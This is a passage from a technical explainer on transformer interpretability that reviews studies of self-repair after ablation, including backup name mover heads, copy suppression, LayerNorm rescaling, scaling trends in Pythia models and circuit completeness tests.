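The 92% is not evidence of a backup either. At layer 23, almost all of the response came from MLP layers. In the intact model, these late MLPs lower the logit of the model's most likely token. When the attention layer stops promoting that token, they lower its logit less. This is the suppressor model from above, with MLPs in place of the later head, and it doesn't require a second pathway.

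Attention played a considerably larger part in the response after ablations at earlier layers, which is the closest the study comes to showing a backup. If layer 20 contributes more when layer 18 is removed, some of its heads may have taken over layer 18's function. But a layer's direct effect is the sum of its heads' direct effects, so it would also rise if a head in layer 20 that had been suppressing the answer stopped doing so. McGrath and colleagues measured only whole layers and left individual heads for later work. Their results show that compensation can be large in a model much bigger than GPT-2 small, but not how much of it comes from backups.

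### Single heads on ordinary text

Ablating a whole layer is a drastic change, and factual prompts are only a small part of the text a language model processes. Rushing and Nanda instead resample-ablated one attention head at a time in GPT-2 and Pythia models and in Llama-7B, using text like that used for pretraining. For the Pythia models and the two smaller GPT-2 models, they used a million tokens from The Pile, the dataset used to train the Pythia models.

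Most heads have a noticeable direct effect on only a few tokens. Rushing and Nanda therefore also looked at the 2% of tokens where each head's direct effect was largest, to measure repair of the head's main function rather than noise. In every model, many heads in the later layers were self-repaired, but only partly, so removing one still worsened the model's predictions on average.

Self-repair varies widely around the averages. Rushing and Nanda plotted results for individual tokens in Pythia-410M and found that even heads that looked well repaired on average were sometimes barely repaired and sometimes overrepaired. When a head was overrepaired, the self-repair was larger than the head's original direct effect, so the model gave the right token a higher logit without the head than with it. For some heads, the direct effect had no clear relationship to what happened after the ablation.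 One of these heads had large direct effects, which suggests that the rest of the model may have compensated for it almost completely.

Rushing and Nanda don't give a single percentage for how much of a head's direct effect the model restores, because a few tokens where the head contributes almost nothing would dominate any average. If a head contributes 0.01 and the later changes add up to 0.2, self-repair is 2,000% of the direct effect. They also call a rule such as "the model repairs 70% of the direct effect of every late head" clearly false, so the 70% from Chinchilla shouldn't be carried over to other models or components.

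Rushing and Nanda mention, as an informal observation, that models don't seem to compensate much for the removal of heads that attend to the previous token or heads that continue repeated sequences. If that holds up, compensation is concentrated in certain functions, including moving names.

A few components matter far more than the rest, so ablation will usually identify them even if partial repair masks half of their effect. Ablation is less reliable for components near the cut-off, where the model may compensate for the loss of one head but not of another that is equally important. A search based on ablation may then keep only the head whose loss isn't repaired. Full repair can also happen on narrow sets of inputs, as it nearly did when Wang and colleagues removed the name movers.

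These experiments show that self-repair is widespread, but not that backup pathways are. For example, Pythia-1B runs each layer's attention heads and MLP in parallel, so no later head or MLP can take over for a head in the last layer. The model still self-repaired when some of these heads were removed, and only the final layer normalisation could have caused this.

Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair is unlikely to have a single clear explanation. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that it does have one, and that it isn't backups. In their account, a later part of the model responds linearly to the size of the intervention, with a slope that exists before any ablation. What looks like repair is often a "counterweight", a part that routinely opposes a signal. They tested this on a task about judging facts in four models, from the Gemma, Qwen, Llama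 and Mistral families, and 68 of the 81 downstream directions they examined fit this pattern. In GPT-2 small on the IOI task, seven of the ten heads that their intervention could reach also fit it, and all seven were counterweights.

A linear response doesn't by itself rule out a backup. In the made-up models above, as the early head's contribution drops from 0.5 to 0, the backup's rises from 0 to 0.3 and the suppressor's rises from −0.3 to 0. Both could change linearly with the same slope, but they can be told apart because only the backup ends up supporting the answer. Still, if most of the components that respond to an ablation are counterweights, most self-repair isn't evidence of a hidden route.

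### Less repair in larger models

Until recently, researchers couldn't easily tell whether compensation grows or shrinks with model size, because their studies used different tasks, ablations and measures. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (Gupta, Kukreja et al., 2026) compares six Pythia models ranging from 410 million to 12 billion parameters. These models were trained on the same data in the same order, so size is the main difference between them.

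Gupta and colleagues used IOI sentences and zero-ablated the heads that attend to the correct name and raise its logit. They split the compensation into three parts:

direct loss − actual loss = R + B + N

The direct loss is the combined direct effect of the ablated heads on the logit difference, and the actual loss is how far the logit difference falls when they are ablated. Self-repair is the gap between the two, as in Rushing and Nanda's measure, but for a group of heads. R is the part that arises because copy-suppression heads, which lower the logit of a name that other heads have promoted, suppress it less after the ablation. B is the net change in all the other heads and MLPs, and N is the part that comes from the final layer normalisation.

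In GPT-2 XL, ablating the ten heads with the largest direct effects produced 0.97 logits of repair. Reduced copy suppression contributed 0.32 and other heads and MLPs contributed 0.51, which leaves about 0.14 for normalisation. Gupta and colleagues call the contribution from other heads and MLPs the backup response, but it may include some MLPs or heads that only suppress the answer less, like those in Chinchilla. Reduced copy suppression and normalisation, neither of which is a backup, together account for nearly half of the repair.

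Ablating ten heads directly lowers the logit difference more in some models than in others, so Gupta and colleagues compared the Pythia models at the same direct loss of 0.5 logits. The smallest model recovered about 0.55 logits, leaving its logit difference slightly higher than before ablation. The largest recovered only about 0.12, so its logit difference fell by about 0.38. Smaller models recovered more, partly because they had more copy suppression to release. Before ablation, copy suppression lowered the logit difference by about 1.1 in the 410-million model, compared with 0.2 in the 12-billion model.

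They also tested whether the heads that respond to the ablation help preserve the answer. They used one set of sentences to identify the heads that accounted for most of the increase in support after the ablation. They then repeated the ablation on 2,000 new sentences while freezing those heads at their values from the intact run. In another condition, they also froze the copy-suppression heads.

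| Model size | Direct loss | Actual loss | Actual loss, responding heads frozen | Actual loss, copy-suppression heads also frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| 1 billion | 0.80 | −0.23 | −0.13 | 0.82 |
| 1.4 billion | 0.76 | −0.03 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| 2.8 billion | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.32 | 1.77 |
| 6.9 billion | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| 12 billion | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

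A negative loss means the model's output favored the right name more strongly after the ablation than before. The three smallest models all overcompensated in this way, while the three largest made up for about a third to a half of the direct loss.

Freezing the responding heads made the damage worse in every model; as a control, heads that had responded little were also frozen. This is stronger evidence than a rise in direct effect alone, because it shows that the model's answer depends on the responding heads being free to change. The source of repair can also differ widely. In the 410-million-parameter model, freezing the responding heads added only about 0.15 to the loss, and freezing the copy-suppression heads as well added a further 0.65, so most of that model's large recovery did not come from a backup.

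In the 12-billion model, freezing the responding heads added about 0.30 to the loss, even though the net change in direct effect across the surviving attention heads, excluding the copy-suppression heads, was only 0.07. Gupta and colleagues suggest that other heads may be changing in the opposite direction and cancelling much of the benefit, but they haven't tested this. The protective response was also much more spread out than in the 1-billion model, with 34 heads accounting for 90% of the positive response instead of one. A backup divided among that many heads would be much harder to find by ablating heads one at a time.

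Whether these heads form a backup pathway depends on what they were doing before the ablation. Gupta and colleagues chose heads whose support for the answer rose afterwards, without requiring that it had started close to zero. Some may already have been doing the same job as the ablated heads and then done more of it. The experiment shows that other heads compensate, and some of them are probably backups, but it doesn't distinguish backups from heads that were already part of the primary pathway.

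The rest of a model can also compensate when heads keep running but supply worse information. Developers often compress a model by storing its weights less precisely, and Gupta and colleagues did this to the same kind of head. In the 410-million-parameter model, a deliberately crude compression of ten heads reduced their combined direct effect by 1.70 logits, but the logit difference fell by only 0.54. With a better method, 55% of the direct loss reached the output in the smallest model and 91% in the largest, though the share didn't rise steadily with model size.

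The decline in compensation with model size is the clearest available evidence on the question, though it comes from one task. OPT, another family of models, showed a similar trend. However, each size has only one trained model, so some of the differences may be accidents of training. The largest model is also far smaller than the leading models of 2026, so it would be risky to conclude from the trend that those models hardly compensate at all. For now, it is safer to measure how much a particular model compensates than to infer it from the trend.

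### Facts recalled through several paths

Most of these experiments removed heads or whole layers. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, studied individual MLP neurons. They looked at what each neuron contributes to the output and tested their ideas by switching neurons off or moving the neurons' outputs to other layers. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, one neuron in layer 28 adds "John" both when the model names the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it names the author of the fourth Gospel.

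Researchers found that the model recalls facts through several paths. They usually had to alter many neurons before it gave a wrong answer. Most of these neurons represented ideas connected with the fact, so the paths are spread out but still interpretable. Tracing only one path would give an incomplete account of how the model recalls the fact.

The number of neurons that must be switched off before a model loses a fact doesn't show whether any of them are backups. Suppose five neurons are active from the start, and each adds 1 to the right answer's margin over the next best answer, for a margin of 5. Switching off one leaves a margin of 4, so the model still gets the fact right. The other four haven't changed, so self-repair is 0. Bringing the margin down to zero would require switching off all five, as it might if four of them were silent backups that switched on one after another.

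The two cases give different faithfulness scores when a circuit leaves neurons out. A circuit with only three of five neurons that work together still gives the right answer, but its margin is 3 instead of 5, so its faithfulness is 0.6 (assuming a margin of zero with everything ablated). The low score is a sign that something is missing. A circuit that contains the one active neuron but leaves out four silent backups has a faithfulness of 1.

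## What causes the compensation, and whether it occurs without ablation

When researchers ablate a component, the final normalisation may scale up the remaining signal, parts that counteracted the component's output may become less active, and other heads may take over its function. Only those other heads form a backup pathway. Anyone relying on a circuit also needs to know whether an ordinary input could trigger the same response without ablation.

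### Rescaling by the final normalisation

Before a transformer converts the residual stream into logits, layer normalisation (LayerNorm) divides the stream by a number proportional to its length as a vector. Ablating a head usually shortens the stream, probably because heads that help to predict a token tend to write in much the same direction as the rest of the stream. LayerNorm then divides by a smaller number, so everything left in the stream has a larger effect on the logits.

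Rushing and Nanda derive the effect for a head that has only the normalisation after it. Let ΔDE be the change in the head's direct effect, measured at the original scale. The new logit is (S/S′)(logit + ΔDE), and subtracting the old logit gives

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1)·logit + (S/S′)·ΔDE

Suppose the correct token has a logit of 10, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and S/S′ is 1.02. Then

Δlogit = 0.02 × 10 + 1.02 × (−0.5) = 0.20 − 0.51 = −0.31

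The logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5, so a 2% change in scale has offset 38% of the loss without any change in another head or MLP. The offset is this large because the 2% applies to the whole logit, which is 20 times as large as the head's contribution.

The choice of ablation affects how often this happens. Rushing and Nanda examined the 2% of tokens on which one head in Pythia-160M had its largest direct effect. The ratio S/S′ was above 1 on 91% of these tokens with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. Zero-ablating another head sometimes raised the correct token's logit, even though the head had contributed positively to it.

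Across several models, rescaling made up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average. This rough figure covers only the 2% of tokens where each head matters most, and Rushing and Nanda capped each token's share between 0% and 100% because the uncapped averages were too extreme to interpret. The average could mean that rescaling repairs 30% of the loss on every token, or all of it on 30% of tokens and none on the rest. They sometimes describe the figure as 30% of self-repair, which is a different quantity. For example, if a head's direct effect is 0.5 and total repair is 0.3, of which rescaling provides 0.15, then rescaling accounts for 30% of the direct effect but half of the repair.

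Rescaling can't be a backup pathway, because it multiplies all the logits by essentially the same factor and so doesn't change which token has the highest logit. It also matters less for a logit difference than for a single logit. A ratio of 1.02 adds only 0.07 to the average IOI logit difference of 3.56.

Ahmad and colleagues found a much smaller role for rescaling in their true/false task. In the one responding neuron they checked in each of three models, rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the change in the neuron's contribution. The two results are compatible because deleting a component usually reduces the norm of the residual stream, while Ahmad and colleagues replaced values with those from a statement of the opposite kind, which doesn't necessarily reduce it.

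### Anti-erasure and copy suppression

In the suppressor model of the previous section, a later component erases part of what an earlier one adds to a logit. Ablating the earlier component leaves the later one less to erase, an effect Rushing and Nanda call anti-erasure.

Individual neurons in the last MLP layer account for some of the compensation. When a head just before that layer was ablated in Pythia-160M, the neuron that compensated most on each token had usually been suppressing the correct token, and suppressed it less after the ablation. A few neurons often account for a large share of the compensation. In Llama-7B, the top neuron out of 11,008 made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in more than 40% of cases.

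Rushing and Nanda estimate that, besides those top neurons, about 40% of the neurons in the layer change a little, in both directions, and that these changes largely cancel. The neurons that compensate most vary with the text. In the Pythia-160M example, no neuron ranked in the top ten for compensation on more than 16% of the tokens examined, so it would be hard to make a fixed list of erasure neurons to add to a circuit.

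Attention heads can also erase. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2024) studied head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 small (L10H7). Given the text "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of the model predict "love" again because it has already appeared. L10H7 detects this prediction, attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely to be the top prediction.

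To measure how much of L10H7's behavior copy suppression explains, McDougall and colleagues removed everything else the head does. The reduced head could only lower the logits of words that it attended to and that the model was already predicting strongly. On ordinary web text, it preserved 76.9% of L10H7's effect on the model's predictions, so copy suppression is most of what the head normally does and not a response to ablation. It is also useful, since the model goes from slightly overconfident to underconfident without L10H7's direct effect, though they don't claim that this is why training produced the head.

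In the IOI task, the name mover heads promote "Mary", and L10H7 and another suppression head, L11H10, push "Mary" back down. McDougall and colleagues ablated the three name movers and measured how much each later component's contribution to the logit difference rose. They then calculated

share of self-repair = rise in one component's contribution / net rise across all later components

L10H7 and L11H10 together accounted for 39%. The other 61% is the net change in everything else, including the MLPs, so it doesn't measure how much the backup heads contribute.

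Copy suppression seems to matter less in larger models. McDougall and colleagues found weaker suppression heads in the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2. They also found that, on IOI sentences, those models had no clear division between heads that promote the right name and heads that suppress it. This fits the decline Gupta and colleagues measured across the Pythia models.

### What switches on the backup heads

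McDougall and colleagues examined the weights that connect the name movers to later heads in GPT-2 small. They found that when a name mover copies a name, suppression heads attend more to that name and backup name mover heads attend less. After the name movers are ablated, the backup heads attend to "Mary" more and copy it, while the suppression heads attend to it less and stop suppressing it. Both changes favor the prediction "Mary", but only the backup heads add new support for it.

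It is still unclear what the backup heads detect. Most of them hardly changed when McDougall and colleagues removed only the obvious candidate, the part of the name movers' output that raises the logit of "Mary", from what the later heads receive. These heads must be responding to something else in the name movers' output.

In Pythia-410M, the signal that triggers compensation may not reach the backup heads directly. Gupta and colleagues removed ten heads that retrieve the correct name, one at a time. As they removed more heads, the backup response grew and copy suppression fell almost to zero. When they instead left the ten heads running but cut their direct input to selected later heads, the suppression heads still suppressed less, but the backup heads' contribution stayed about the same or fell slightly. Components between the two groups may pass on the signal, or the backup heads may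 need several changes at once to respond.

Knowing what controls the gate helps predict when a backup will become active. In the toy model with two features, the gate could depend on either the sentence or the primary pathway's output. The GPT-2 small results suggest that the primary pathway's output at least partly controls the gating of these backup heads. If so, an input that produces little output from the name movers could activate the backup heads without an ablation. But listing such inputs from the weights alone requires knowing what the backup heads detect.

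### Dropout and "natural dropout"

Copy suppression improves a model's predictions on ordinary text, so its role in self-repair could be a side effect. Backup heads are harder to explain, because users don't ablate a model's heads, and a head that worked only after an ablation would waste parameters.

Wang and colleagues suggested that dropout causes the compensation. Dropout sets some of a network's values to zero at random on each training step, so the network learns not to depend too heavily on any of them. A model trained this way might well develop backup heads.

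McGrath and colleagues found compensation in a Chinchilla model trained without dropout or any technique that skips whole layers, so dropout is not necessary for self-repair. They say this disproves the hypothesis that dropout causes self-repair, but dropout could still have contributed to the backup heads in GPT-2 small. A better test would be to train two models that differ only in whether they use dropout, and compare their backups.

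McGrath and colleagues suggest that something like dropout may happen even when a model is trained without it. If an update during training occasionally breaks a component, a model with a spare would be harmed less, so training might favour spares. They call this "natural dropout" and stress that it is conjecture. They also mention superposition as a possible cause, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by spreading them over shared neurons.

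Ahmad and colleagues found the same kind of response in the base versions of their four models, so at least some of the compensation seems to arise before a model is trained to follow instructions. This finding doesn't explain why the compensation develops.

### Iterative inference

Rushing and Nanda discuss another explanation, the iterative inference hypothesis, which doesn't require training to reward backup components. Under this hypothesis, each layer refines the model's prediction in the residual stream, so many heads may be able to do the same job. For example, an early part of the model writes a signal that a name needs to be copied, and the first capable head copies it and writes another signal that the job is done. If researchers ablate that head, the "done" signal never appears, and a later head copies the name instead.

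Some heads contribute less when more of their own output is added to their input. Rushing and Nanda call these heads self-repressing. In GPT-2 medium, they multiplied one head's output by three and added it to the residual stream that the same head reads. The head then contributed less to the correct token, and the reduction grew in proportion to the multiplier as they varied it from one to five.

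Another experiment gave the backup name movers in GPT-2 small the residual stream that the name movers read, and the backups began to copy names. So both groups can respond to the same signal, and the backups normally don't copy names because the stream has changed by the time it reaches them.

The evidence for iterative inference is mixed. Some heads are self-reinforcing, contributing more after receiving their own output. Heads that attend to the previous token or continue repeated sequences appear not to be compensated for, which is odd if most jobs have several heads that can do them. Some computations also need particular heads in a particular order. In the IOI circuit, the S-inhibition heads have to identify the repeated name before the name movers can avoid it, so a later layer can't simply redo the whole task. Rushing and Nanda think that iterative inference may describe only some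 heads.

### Parts that look redundant only on a narrow set of inputs

The remark by Wang and colleagues that may matter most for distribution shift is in a footnote. They think training is unlikely to produce perfectly redundant parts, but that parts are more likely to look redundant when researchers study only a small portion of the training data. IOI sentences are a very small portion of that data.

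The IOI circuit contains an example. Besides the duplicate token heads, it has induction heads, which attend from the second "John" to the word after the first one. In IOI sentences, both kinds write the same useful information about the repeated name. On random sequences that repeat, however, an induction head helps predict the next token by copying what followed last time. Someone who saw only IOI sentences could take the two kinds of head for spares of each other. (Neither is a silent backup here, since both are active in the intact model.)

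Research on copy suppression shows that a narrow dataset can mislead. Other researchers had noticed heads that suppress the expected continuation of a repeated random sequence. McDougall and colleagues call these anti-induction heads and compared them with the heads that suppress the right name in IOI sentences. Across several model families, heads that did one strongly tended to do the other strongly too, so two behaviours that seemed specific to their tasks were probably the same general mechanism.

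If backups exist because of dropout, training has rewarded them for performing the same function as the primary pathway, so when one takes over on a new input, we should expect roughly the same answer. The circuit would be an incomplete explanation, but its predictions might still be right. If a component only looks like a backup because the dataset is narrow, there is no reason to expect it to agree with the primary pathway on other inputs. It has its own function, and a new input can activate it while the primary pathway is working normally. Its contribution might then help, interfere or favour a different answer.

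The backup name mover that seems to track the subjects of clauses may be such a part. It works slightly against the right answer in IOI sentences, but the same behaviour would help on text where the subject is the right continuation. Wang and colleagues didn't study this head closely enough to confirm its usual job.

### The case that self-repair is an artefact

Ablation may put a model into an internal state that no input could produce. The model was never trained to behave sensibly in such a state, so its response may reveal little about how it normally works. Rushing and Nanda take this objection seriously, partly because they first assumed that models learn mechanisms specifically for self-repair, then found that some of the repair came from LayerNorm rescaling a residual stream whose norm the ablation had reduced. Other cases of self-repair might have equally uninteresting causes.

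If two internal values always rise and fall together, replacing one with its value from another input can create an abnormal combination, even though each value is normal on its own. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes this problem and finds that many kinds of intervention push models away from their natural states. This is sometimes harmless, but in synthetic examples it activates a hidden pathway while the network still gives the output the experimenter expected, so the result seems to confirm the wrong explanation.

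*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) recounts an earlier disagreement over patching only part of a model's internal state. One group showed that such a patch can work by activating a dormant parallel pathway, and another questioned how common this is in practice. To provide cases where the truth is known, the 2026 study adds pathways to real models. These pathways have no effect on the benchmark prompts but would look important in the wrong experiment.

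Ahmad and colleagues show how an ordinary ablation can overshoot. They place every replacement value on a scale that they call the dose:

λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

Here v is the replacement value, m is the midpoint between a neuron's values on a true statement and its false counterpart, and Δ is the counterpart's value minus the original's. A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 removes its information about which of the two statements was given, and −1 sets it to its value on the opposite statement.

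Suppose a neuron has the value 3 on a true statement and 1 on the false version. The midpoint is 2 and Δ is 1 − 3 = −2. Zero ablation sets its value v to 0, so the dose is 2 × 2 / (−2) = −2. Zero ablation therefore inserts a "false" signal twice as strong as an actual false statement would produce, rather than removing the neuron's signal.

Suppose a later neuron opposes the first and contributes −0.3λ to the right answer's margin. It contributes −0.3 in the intact model and would contribute 0 if the ablation removed only the information. At a dose of −2, it would contribute +0.6 if its response stayed linear that far, though the real figure would probably be smaller because most of the responses that Ahmad and colleagues measured level off beyond −1. The neuron is still only opposing its input, but its positive contribution makes it look like a backup. Checking whether a component supports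 the answer after an ablation therefore distinguishes backups from suppressors only if the ablation doesn't reverse the original signal.

A model can contain a backup that no input activates. McGrath and colleagues give a toy formula for self-repair in which a first component normally passes on its input, u, and a second adds u only if the first component's value isn't u. If the first component is ablated, the second replaces it perfectly. Without ablation, the first component's value is u on every input, so the second always adds zero. A circuit that omitted the second component would be correct on all possible inputs and would fail only when somebody changed the model's internals.

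### Evidence from models with nothing ablated

Rushing and Nanda observed that backup name movers also copy names in ordinary text when the model is intact, so this ability can't be an artefact of ablation. Their observation is the best reply to the objection that compensation is such an artefact.

Rushing and Nanda don't report how often this happens, or whether the primary name movers were inactive at the time. The observation shows that these heads have an ordinary use, as we'd expect if they are redundant only on IOI sentences, but not that they take over when the primary pathway fails on an unusual input. Because it covers only one group of heads in a small model, much of the self-repair in other models could still be an artefact.

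Studying the intact model on the original dataset wouldn't settle the question either. *Conditional Co-Ablation* points out that measuring one component at a time can fail to distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant component. The backup looks different only once it is active, which requires an intervention or another kind of input.

Without ablation, the evidence is stronger for suppression than for backups. Besides the results for L10H7 on web text, Ahmad and colleagues found opposing responses at doses between −1 and 1, a range that true and false statements produce naturally. Lines fitted to three doses predicted the response at two intermediate doses with a median error of 9% of each component's range. Components also tended to respond more strongly when their input weights were better aligned with the output of the altered neuron. So the connection is part of the trained model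 and doesn't appear only in extreme states. But most of these components opposed the signal, so the result mainly supports anti-erasure.

Models can also recover from damage to the input. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) deleted, replaced or misspelled parts of prompts and found that models often still gave the right answer. They tested five language models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and small transformers they had trained only on clean number sequences. The small models recovered too, so they didn't need training on damaged inputs to do so.

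This is compensation without ablation, but it needn't involve a backup pathway. If one number is missing from "2, 4, 6, 8, 10", the others still show the pattern, and the usual pathway may be able to use that redundancy in the input. When Garg and Beck copied internal values from a clean run into a run on damaged input, the values that mattered most in early layers were at the damaged positions. In later layers, they were at undamaged positions, and eventually at the position where the model makes its prediction. Switching off all the heads in any one layer of a small model usually left accuracy about the same, so recovery didn't depend on a particular set of heads in one layer. Garg and Beck treat this recovery as related to self-repair after ablation but distinct from it.

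### Predictions for unusual inputs

The explanations lead to different expectations about an input on which the primary pathway contributes less than usual.

| Explanation | Expected effect on an unusual input | Tests so far |
|---|---|---|
| LayerNorm rescaling | If the stream is shorter, the logits grow slightly but keep their order | Ablation only |
| Anti-erasure and copy suppression | Suppression eases when there is less to suppress, and no new route appears | L10H7 on ordinary web text, but not on inputs chosen to weaken the primary pathway |
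| Dropout or natural dropout | A spare part gives much the same answer | Self-repair occurs without dropout; natural dropout is untested |
| Iterative inference | A later head does the job if an earlier one has left it undone | Changes to internal values only |
| Redundancy on a narrow set of inputs | A "backup" does its usual job, even if the primary pathway is working, and may favour another answer | Backup name movers copy names in ordinary text, but their effect on answers there is unmeasured |
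| Artefact of ablation | No compensation, unless the input produces a state like the ablated one | The backup name movers' ordinary activity counts against it for those heads only |

More than one of these explanations can be true of the same model. In GPT-2 small, copy suppression explains part of the repair on the IOI task, and the backup heads may exist because they do something useful elsewhere.

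A direct test would check whether, in the intact model, the backup heads contribute more on natural sentences where the name movers contribute little than on other sentences. Researchers would then ablate the backup heads to see whether the answer depends on them. None of the studies described here has run this test. An increase in the backup heads' contribution would support iterative inference if they produced the answer that the name movers normally produce. It would support redundancy on a narrow set of inputs if they were performing some other function.

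Passages that repeat both "Mary" and "John" would be a reasonable place to start looking for compensation without ablation, since GPT-2 small makes many more mistakes on them. Wang and colleagues noticed that the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "Mary" in these passages as well as the second "John". Those heads belong to the circuit, so at least part of the change occurs inside it. Wang and colleagues didn't report what the backup heads did in these passages.

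## How to find the pathways a sufficient circuit leaves out

Wang and colleagues found the backup name mover heads because they removed all three name movers at once. Most circuit searches remove one part at a time, so they tend to miss backups. Researchers can look for omitted pathways by removing several parts together, restoring parts to a damaged run, or searching again after removing the whole circuit. All three methods use the inputs on which researchers found the circuit, so they mostly reveal backups that respond to a change inside the model.

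### Why removing one part at a time misses backups

An ablation experiment counts a component as a cause of some behaviour if removing it changes the behaviour. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) points out that this standard fails in some cases philosophers have long discussed. In one, Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, and either rock would break it on its own.

In overdetermination, Suzy and Billy throw rocks that hit a bottle at the same time. The bottle would still have broken if only one of them had thrown, so neither throw counts as a cause. In preemption, Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks the bottle, but Billy's would have broken it if she hadn't thrown. Mueller treats backup heads as a case of preemption, in which the primary pathway corresponds to Suzy's rock and the backup heads to Billy's.

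The toy model that scores questions can show both preemption and overdetermination. Features a and b are both 1 on "Where is the station?". If the backup has a gate that depends on the primary pathway's output, this is a case of preemption. If we remove the gate, so that each pathway adds 3 on this sentence, and cap the total score at 3, it becomes a case of overdetermination.

| Pathways removed | Score with a gated backup | Score with two active pathways and a cap |
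|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 3 |
| Primary only | 3 | 3 |
| Second pathway only | 3 | 3 |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

When the backup compensates fully, removing either pathway alone doesn't change the score, so a search that measures only the score would leave out both. Real searches usually find the primary pathway, because compensation is often incomplete and removing the primary still lowers the score somewhat, and because some searches, such as Wang and colleagues', measure direct effects. But the backup has no direct effect to measure until the primary is removed.

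Once researchers know the primary pathway, they can remove it and see what becomes important. Mueller thinks this makes preemption easier to find than overdetermination, where there may be no known starting point. Testing every combination of heads quickly becomes impractical. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads and 487,344 sets of three, and a redundant group could be larger than three.

Mueller argues that missing a few components matters even in a model with thousands of them, because models may store some kinds of information more redundantly than others, and the omissions would then be concentrated in those kinds of information. A redundant component may still have a small effect when removed alone, but circuit searches usually discard anything below a cut-off, so they can still miss it.

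Simultaneous overdetermination occurs when several components are active at once and each is enough to produce the answer. Mueller didn't know of a demonstrated case in a large language model. When several components push towards the same answer, their effects often add up, so removing any one of them makes a measurable difference. But narrow data could make overdetermination seem to occur. Mueller's example is a neuron that detects geography terms and another that detects political terms, both of which make country names more likely. More varied questions would separate the two neurons' effects.

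### The completeness test

Faithfulness compares the circuit with the intact model. Wang and colleagues proposed a stricter standard, completeness, which compares them again after removing the same parts from both. Let F be the average logit difference, C the circuit, M the full model and K any set of parts in the circuit. The circuit is complete if

|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

is small for every possible K. When K is empty, this is just the gap between the circuit and the intact model.

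Suppose the proposed circuit for the toy model contains only the primary pathway, and the backup's gate again reads the primary's output. The circuit and the model both score 3 on "Where is the station?", so the gap is 0. If K is the primary pathway, removing it leaves nothing in the circuit, which then scores 0. The model still scores 3 because its backup switches on. The gap is now 3, which shows that the circuit leaves out the backup.

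A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million possible sets K, so nobody can test them all. Wang and colleagues chose ten sets at random, one for each class of head (all the name movers, for example), and ten by a greedy search. The greedy search built K one part at a time to make the gap as large as possible.

The IOI circuit passed with the random sets and the classes, where every gap was small. The greedy search, however, found sets of heads whose removal left gaps of up to 3.09 between the circuit and the model, or 87% of the intact model's logit difference. (This circuit's faithfulness is also 87%, but that is a coincidence.)

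The easier completeness tests still revealed missing heads that the faithfulness test had not. Wang and colleagues also ran them on a simpler circuit without the backup heads, which was about as faithful as the full circuit. When they removed random sets or whole classes of heads from both the model and this simpler circuit, the model performed much better.

The greedy search found similarly large gaps for both circuits, so it showed that both were incomplete but not that one was better. The sets it found usually mixed heads from several classes, and Wang and colleagues left them for later work. Some of the 3.09 gap may come from further backups. Some may also come from removing an odd combination of heads, which could push the circuit and the model into different abnormal states.

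Including a backup head in the circuit also has to be justified, because removing it while the other heads are intact changes little. Wang and colleagues counted a head as necessary if removing it changed the logit difference after some other set of heads had already been removed. For most heads, that set was the rest of the head's class. Measured this way, every head in the circuit contributed at least 1% of the original logit difference.

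Some researchers use a test that takes less compute, removing the whole circuit from the model and checking whether the behaviour survives. This tests only one choice of K, and it can miss a backup that shares parts with the circuit. The backup name movers probably rely on the same S-inhibition heads as the regular ones. Removing the entire simpler circuit would remove those heads too, and the backups would lose the information they need to copy the right name. Removing only the name movers reveals the backups, so each class is worth testing separately even if removing the whole circuit destroys the behaviour.

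### AND, OR and ADDER gates

Completeness tests can show that something is missing, but not what it is. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, tried to change the search itself so that it omits less. They describe how several parts of a model can feed into one receiving part:

- In an AND gate, the receiver responds only if all its inputs are present.
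- In an OR gate, any one input is enough.
- In an ADDER gate, each input contributes separately and the contributions add up.

Which of these a search finds depends on whether it uses noising or denoising. Both methods use a clean prompt, such as the usual Mary and John sentence, and a corrupted one in which Alice gives the drink instead of John. Noising runs the model on the clean prompt and replaces some of its internal values with those from the corrupted prompt. Denoising runs the model on the corrupted prompt and restores some of the clean values. Most circuit searches use noising.

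Suppose a gate has two inputs, each of which is 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. We change one input at a time:

| Gate | Clean run | Clean run, one input corrupted | Corrupted run | Corrupted run, one input restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| ADDER | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Noising finds both inputs of an AND gate, because corrupting either one turns the gate off. Denoising one input at a time misses them, because the gate stays off while the other input is corrupted. Denoising does find both inputs of an OR gate, since restoring either one turns the gate on. Noising one at a time misses them because the other input keeps the gate on. Both methods find the inputs of an ADDER gate.

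Noising can still find part of an OR gate if the search is sequential. A greedy search corrupts the first input and leaves it corrupted because the output doesn't change. Corrupting the second input then turns the gate off, so the search keeps that input in the circuit. Which input it keeps depends on the order of the search. Gradient-based methods estimate the effect of each connection while all the others are intact, so they can miss both inputs.

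A circuit can be both faithful and incomplete because, to reproduce the model's output, it needs every input of its AND and ADDER gates but only one input of each OR gate. A search that favours small circuits will therefore drop the other OR inputs, and we would expect to find backups among them.

#### Silent backups and denoising

Both inputs to the OR gate in the table are active in the clean run, so it is a case of overdetermination. A silent backup is harder to find. In the toy model with a gated backup, suppose the clean prompt is "Where is the station?" and the corrupted prompt is "The station is closed." The backup outputs 0 on both, so restoring its clean output to the corrupted run would have no effect and would not reveal the backup.

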